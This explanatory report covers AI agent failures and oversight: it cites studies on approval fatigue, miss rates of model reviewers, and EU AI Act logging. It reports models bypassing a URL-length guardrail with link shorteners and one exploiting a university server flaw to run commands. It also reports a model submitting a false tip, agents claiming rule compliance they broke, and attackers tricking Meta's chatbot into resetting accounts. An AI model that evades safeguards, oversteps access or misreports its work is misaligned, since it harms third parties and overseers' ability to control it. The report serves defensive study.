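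Adding "don't submit forms" to the instructions would have been less reliable. In a separate test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission. The model still submitted real forms several times because it wrongly expected the button to lead to another confirmation page, Search Engine Journal reports.

Anthropic ended the process that produced the tip, added a validation step for future tests and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

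### Working around a limit

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. Anthropic is changing how it trains Claude to make this less common, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The PocketOS agent's search for a token after its login problem also fits this description.

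One of these workarounds defeated a guardrail directly. Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its page-fetching tools accept, partly to block injection attacks. Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, used free link-shortening services to get past the limit, because the check measured the shortened address. A better check would follow the link and measure the address it leads to.

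In a more serious case, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. The model found a script on the same server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, and discovered a flaw that let it run commands. It then finished its calculations on the university's server. This recovery would count as a success by the measure used in the experiments on error messages, which was whether the task went on to work.

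### Password resets on Instagram

People attacked Instagram accounts by deliberately deceiving Meta's AI support assistant. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* recounts that Meta had promised the assistant would make account recovery "faster and simpler". An attacker told the assistant which account to recover and asked it to use an email address the attacker controlled. The reset went to that address, and the attacker chose a new password.

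*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The attacks began around 17 April 2026, according to a state filing, and continued until early June. Engadget initially reported that two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, didn't protect accounts. Whittaker's later report, which draws on Meta's formal notice to the authorities, says the flaw affected accounts without two-factor authentication.

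The attacker's request passed the simplest checks because the account was real and the email address was well-formed. The system also considered the requester's location, but attackers used software to appear near the account's owner. The system did not compare the address in the request with the one on file. In its notice, Meta says that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and attributes the failure to a bug in separate code that should have made this comparison.

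This distinction matters for repairing the system. No record could show whether the sighting in the Philadelphia case was real, but here Meta had the address on file, and ordinary code could have compared the two addresses without interpreting the conversation. A stricter language model might have refused some of the requests, but its decisions would have been based on the requester's story, when the address on file could have settled most cases.

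The comparison would block some legitimate requests. A thief may have already replaced the address on file for a stolen account, and some account owners lose access to their old email. These owners need another way to prove who they are, and attackers will try to use it too.

Meta could also have found the bug from its own records. Its system was supposed to reject every reset to an unfamiliar address, so a daily program that compared the addresses used with those on file would have exposed the error after the first case. The attacks lasted about six weeks and affected an average of more than 400 accounts a day. In the support system, each attack looked like a successful account recovery by a customer. Meta has since disabled the chatbot and removed the code that let it reset accounts.

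### Failure records in papers and on GitHub

Three incidents are too few to show which failures are typical. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) compared 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 failures from GitHub. The GitHub failures came from 467 problem reports and proposed fixes in 229 projects.

A language model split each report into separate faults, and a person checked the splits. Each failure was then labelled by type, by the stage of the agent's work where it arose, and by the ability involved. A second person independently labelled a sample of 150 GitHub failures. Agreement was good but far from perfect, with Cohen's kappa between 0.65 and 0.71, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

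| Category | Papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Stage: the model and its training | 30.2% | 6.0% |
| Stage: planning | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| Stage: carrying out the task | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| Type: failure of an outside service or tool | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Type: misuse of a tool by the agent | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Type: badly formatted input | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Type: misinterpreted observation | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Type: planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |

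The difference isn't due to a few unusual projects. The gap at the execution stage stayed between 43 and 47 percentage points when Li and colleagues left out the ten largest projects, gave every project equal weight and merged repeated mentions. It was 47 points when they used only the 22 papers that tested language-model agents.

Failure records on GitHub include 771 cases that arose when an agent tried to take an action during a task. The main cause was outside the agent in 61% of them, while the agent's misuse of tools accounted for 20%. In a failure with an outside cause, the agent might send a correct request to a service that has gone offline or changed its interface. A guardrail that checks calls can't prevent this, because there is nothing wrong with the call.

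### Errors that produce a message

The GitHub figures may understate how often agents plan badly compared with how often they have trouble with tools. A failed call usually produces an error message, which a developer can copy into a problem report. An agent that sells a metal cube below cost or cancels a booking without checking the date produces no such message. Some tool failures are also hidden, as when a service ignores a search filter and reports success. These errors often affect customers, who have no reason to report them on GitHub even if they notice them.

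The search method strengthened this effect. Li and colleagues looked for terms such as "bug", "timeout", "invalid output" and "crash", then removed records without enough detail to analyse. The search could have missed a report that "the agent chose an expensive supplier", because it might not have included any of these terms.

Suppose failures of type i happen n(i) times and reach the records with probability r(i). Their share of the records is

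n(i)r(i) / Σ n(j)r(j), summing over every type j.

Suppose agents make 100 failed calls and 100 poor decisions, and developers report half of the failed calls but only 5% of the poor decisions. The records then contain 50 failed calls and five poor decisions, so failed calls make up 91% of the records but only half of the failures.

The same formula can estimate how much reporting bias it would take to explain the difference. Suppose the papers' figure of 30.7% were the true share of failures that arise during execution. The GitHub share would be 77.3% if those failures were about 7.7 times as likely as others to enter the records. That is a large bias, but it isn't implausible when one kind of failure stops a program and another leaves it running.

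The papers have their own biases. Researchers usually set tasks with known answers, so they can recognise a bad plan even when every call works. They also choose which weaknesses to study, and simulated services, such as an airline's, rarely go offline during an experiment. Li and colleagues therefore warn that neither collection measures how common each failure is in use. Both collections also end in mid-2025, before the current generation of models. A later search found 69 more failures in 12 papers, and 68 of them fitted the existing types. This supports the categories but doesn't confirm the percentages.

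Adding a guardrail can change the records. If a service has been silently ignoring a misspelled filter and a developer adds a schema check that rejects it, logged errors rise even though fewer users get wrong answers. A company that judges its agents by error counts could then conclude that the check made them worse.

### Missing rates and unnoticed failures

Incident reports don't include the number of similar tasks that went well, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them. The law professor in PhillyVoice imagines agents that carry out a million tasks a day and make a certain mistake once in 10,000 tasks, or 100 times a day. If the public learns of one in 50 of those mistakes, it hears of two a day. It would also hear of two a day if the mistake happened once in 500,000 tasks and every case became public, so nobody could work out the actual rate from the reports alone.

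Even when the number of transcripts is known, it isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. Most of those transcripts probably came from runs in which nothing similar could have happened, so dividing the few cases found by 481 million would understate the rate. The relevant denominator is the number of runs in which the model had a hacking task and an unintended internet connection.

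Incidents also can't show how often guardrails succeed. If a narrower token had stopped the PocketOS deletion, Crane would have had nothing to publish, and Railway would have had at most one more rejected request in its logs. A check that stopped 999 of 1,000 harmful calls and one that stopped none could each appear in the news once. Comparing them requires records of rejected calls and a way to tell which rejections were correct.

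The dates of discovery suggest that many failures go unnoticed. The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed went back to April, but it didn't begin the transcript review that exposed them until 23 July. No complaint from an affected organisation prompted that review or the later one that found the Philadelphia tip. A company that deletes its transcripts after 30 days would have had no record of the tip by then.

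Companies can estimate an agent's failure rate by examining randomly chosen runs instead of waiting for complaints. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. If reviewers find no failures in 3,000 random runs, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, assuming the reviewers recognise every failure. To do that, they would have needed to see the web page as well as the submitted text for the Philadelphia tip, and the complete table when a tool silently returned half of it.

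## Evidence on human and model review

When a harmful call passes every coded check, only a person or a model reviewer can stop it before it runs. Most measurements of how well these reviewers do this come from studies of coding agents, which ask for approval before running commands on a developer's computer. In the largest experiment, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

### How often people approve

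Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, gives a later figure of 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If 1% were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users do reject some requests, including 39% of the longer plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

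Many users turn off permission prompts. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover every Python or Node.js program, so the agent can run almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI staff.

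*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions in advance. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

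*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users' repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than a wish not to be asked again.

### How well people spot a dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a setting in which a model reviewer replaces the human approver. The published totals imply this breakdown:

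| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Having a person review the commands that auto mode allowed would have helped very little, since testers rejected only six of those 116 commands.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely cause, but testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50.

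Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't risking their own projects, and developers working on their own code might be more careful. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

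### What the prompt displays

Sometimes an approval prompt gives no sign of the problem. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are acceptable. The user can detect the breach only by connecting the attachment with the earlier step, when the agent copied the raw rows.

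*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on requests like this. Eighty volunteers each judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
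| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the invoice case, the last prompt shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, without labelling this a violation. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information was associated with a further gain, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more.

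Half of the requests were harmful, far more than in ordinary use, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. They still approved about a quarter of the harmful ones with the best prompt. With each of the two most detailed prompts, they approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps. The experiment assumed that the stated effects were correct. In a separate test, the software that produces them detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a person would get no warning about the rest.

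People without software experience face a similar problem with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

| Who decides | Actions beyond the task that went ahead |
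|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 40% |
| A model handles routine actions and refers the rest to the user | 46% |
| The user sets a rule in advance for each kind of action | 60% |

The model referred all seven of these actions to the user, which was perfect screening by the study's standard, but users approved nearly half of them. Users who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved 67% of the prompts for actions beyond the task. They had fewer prompts than the users who approved every action, so prompt fatigue doesn't readily explain the difference.

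Some approvals were probably deliberate. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people might welcome. But users reported a high sense of control under all three designs, so asking whether they felt in control would not have revealed how the assistant's actions differed.

### How often model reviewers are wrong

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without review. For most other actions, such as shell commands, a fast first stage allows or flags each call, and a slower second stage reconsiders the flagged ones.

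The model reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and removed the results because attackers can hide instructions in them. As a result, if an agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't check whether the ID came from a search or the agent made it up.

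Anthropic measured two kinds of error:

| | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The miss rates come from only 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded what the user had authorised, so the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 0.4% is much more precise because it comes from 10,000 real tool calls. An employee had denied each of the 52 actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample contains no mistakes that everybody overlooked.

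In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. In the airline experiments, PolicyGuard's reviewer made the opposite mistake when it rejected a customer's clear consent because the reply was longer than "yes".

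Other tests have produced very different miss rates. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which auto mode missed up to 81% of harmful actions and 36.8% of actions fell outside the reviewer's scope. A miss rate should therefore come with a description of the test cases, including whether it counts actions that never reach the reviewer. The monitor in the fabrication study also had a limited scope, because it acted only after a visible error.

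OpenAI's reviewer for its coding agent Codex caught 90.3% of made-up cases in which the agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a typical 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and the reviewer judges the other 720. It denies seven. The agent finds another way in four cases and asks the user in three, so the user gets three interruptions instead of 720. These counts measure how much work the reviewer saves, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful.

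Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether model reviewers can recognise valid permission. They kept each operation the same and changed only the evidence of permission, for example by withdrawing the authority to issue a refund. Two of the eight reviewers correctly judged all 80 permitted and all 80 forbidden requests. Another, Nemotron, allowed 58 of the forbidden requests. A reviewer designed to detect harmful content allowed 72, probably because an unauthorised refund contains nothing offensive.

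A second reviewer can cause more errors than it prevents. In a test with 1,215 requests, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. Also requiring a second reviewer's approval prevented the one bad approval but blocked another 171 legitimate requests.

### A worked example with 10,000 calls

Suppose agents make 10,000 calls and 1% of them, or 100, are harmful. With Anthropic's error rates, the results would be:

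| | Harmful calls missed | Harmful calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 17 | 83 | 40 | 123 |
| First stage alone | 7 | 93 | 842 | 935 |

Two-thirds of the blocked calls are harmful when both stages are used, compared with a tenth when only the first is used. The median time with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study was 33 seconds. If a person spent that long on each blocked call, the 123 calls blocked with both stages would take a little over an hour to review, and the 935 blocked with the first stage alone would take more than eight and a half hours.

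These results depend heavily on how common harmful calls are. If only 10 of the 10,000 calls were harmful, the two-stage reviewer would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. A person checking the blocked calls would find that five out of six were harmless, and could start approving them without checking carefully.

Letting a person overrule the model can also make the outcome worse. At the approval rates for the best prompt, the person would release 34 of the 40 harmless calls but also 20 of the 83 harmful ones, raising the number of harmful calls carried out from 17 to 37. Ignoring the reviewer's time, these releases are worthwhile only if blocking a harmless call is more than about 60% as bad as carrying out a harmful one.

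Having a person review all 10,000 calls would be much worse. At 16 seconds each, it would take about 45 hours. At the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, 86 of the 100 harmful calls would still go through.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer judges perfectly up to a set number of reviews, then each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, referring every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Referring only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through.

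Turan assumed that the reviewer tires, so the simulation can't show that real people do. Anthropic's testers caught fewer commands later in a session, but they missed most even at the start. Shortening the queue would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### Why fewer rejections may not mean better decisions

Managers may watch the number of rejected calls to judge whether an agent is improving. If N is the number of calls, π the share that are harmful, m the reviewer's miss rate and f the share of harmless calls it blocks, then

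rejected calls = N[π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

The number of rejections falls if the agent makes fewer harmful calls, but also if the reviewer misses more of them. In the example, the reviewer rejects 123 calls and misses 17 harmful ones. Suppose that next month the agent again makes 100 harmful calls, but more of them resemble something the user asked for, and the miss rate rises to 50%. The reviewer then rejects 90 calls, 27% fewer than before, while the harmful calls carried out nearly triple, from 17 to 50.

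Rejections can fall even when the agent's requests stay the same. In one of Jing and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B reviewed 160 requests and had to explain its decisions in a set structure. The software blocked any request whose review it couldn't read. It blocked 150 requests, including all 80 forbidden ones, but the model had denied only 22 of those 80. The other 58 were blocked because their reviews were misformatted. When constrained decoding fixed the format, the number of blocked requests fell to 89. All 80 forbidden requests were still blocked, so the fall came entirely from approving more legitimate ones.

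A high number of denials doesn't prove good protection. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work", but that conclusion depends on how many of the denials were correct.

To find out whether decisions have improved, reviewers also have to examine calls that the checks accepted. A random sample has to be large, because only 17 of the 9,877 accepted calls in the first month of the example are harmful. Reviewers can use their time better by sampling more heavily from refunds, deletions and other actions that can do serious damage, as long as they correct for this when they estimate the overall rate of harmful calls.

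### The records a reviewer needs

An approval can be correct when somebody gives it and wrong by the time the agent acts, as in threshold laundering, where a later step pushes an approved value over its limit. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, follow an outdated approval through submission 8871, an application to insure commercial property worth $8.2 million:

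1. Software extracts three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines from the documents.
2. The agent summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy.
3. A junior underwriter approves on the basis of this summary, but a property of this value needs senior approval.
4. A senior underwriter reviews all three exceptions and approves.
5. An inspection company reports a fourth exception.
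6. The agent tries to issue the policy.

At step 6, the call is well-formed and a senior underwriter has approved the application. A check that looks only for that approval will accept the call. To find the error, a reviewer needs several records:

| Record | What it reveals in submission 8871 |
|---|---|
| Evidence consulted, with its sources | The documents contained three exceptions, not one |
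| The agent's summary, stored separately | The summary didn't match the evidence |
| The approver's identity and authority | The first approver was too junior |
| The version of the rules in force | Which level of approval the property needed at the time |
| The state of the case at approval | The senior underwriter approved before the fourth exception arrived |

The agent's own account can't replace these records. In the office-task audit, agents confidently reported that they had followed rules they had broken.

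Bhadane and colleagues propose storing every fact and rule that an approval relied on. If any of them changes, permission to act is cancelled until the system checks the case again. Unrelated changes have no effect. The final check and the action must happen without a gap, or another change could occur between them.

In a test on 42 scripted cases, the system identified all 15 approvals that later changes had made invalid and stopped 14 of the actions in time. In the remaining case, the change came after the system had sent the action, so the effect had to be compensated. Referrals to a person rose from 5 to 14 of the 43 actions. The system also held up one harmless case, in which the amount had changed but stayed within the same approval limit.

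The researchers wrote the cases and rules themselves and compared their system with one that never rechecked approvals. An ordinary policy check just before each action could have caught many of the same changes. The stored history is most useful afterwards, to help a reviewer determine whether the senior underwriter made a poor decision or a good one that went out of date.

### Three failures at a financial company

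Real failures of this kind have occurred in customer service at a digital-asset company. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Is Not Authority*, describe three, none of which the company's earlier system intercepted:

| What the agent did | What the system needed to check |
|---|---|
| Repeated the same answer about resetting identity verification after the customer came back to the question | Whether it had already given that answer without resolving the problem |
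| Quoted a fee from a general schedule to a customer on a different fee tier | The customer's current tier |
| Moved a repeated request from a restricted country to the next stage with no record of where to refer it | Whether a referral route existed |

The first answer was factually correct both times, so a fact-checker would have approved it. Whether repeating it was a serious error is debatable, but it left the customer without help. The fee quote is a clearer mistake, and code could have caught it by looking up the account.

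The count of zero out of three can't be used to estimate the earlier system's overall miss rate, because Tang and colleagues selected cases that had already got through. They argue that their newer system's rules would have handled all three differently, but they worked this out afterwards and didn't run the system on the cases. The newer system has since handled real customer requests, and they report a positive internal review but give no error rates.

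### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep records and provide human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance. An agent that books flights or insures commercial property would probably not count as high-risk.

A high-risk system must automatically record events over its lifetime, in enough detail to help identify risks and monitor how it operates. Its provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

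The Act also requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They need suitable training and authority, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An approval button wouldn't meet these requirements if the person pressing it had no way to recognise a bad request.

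These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

A company could keep logs for the required six months and still be unable to reconstruct how an agent reached a decision. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared the Act with other standards relevant to drug development. Many of these standards call for audit trails or event logs, but few define how to reconstruct an agent's steps from its first search to its final output. In submission 8871, a log that recorded only "policy issued, senior approval present" would have left out the fourth exception.
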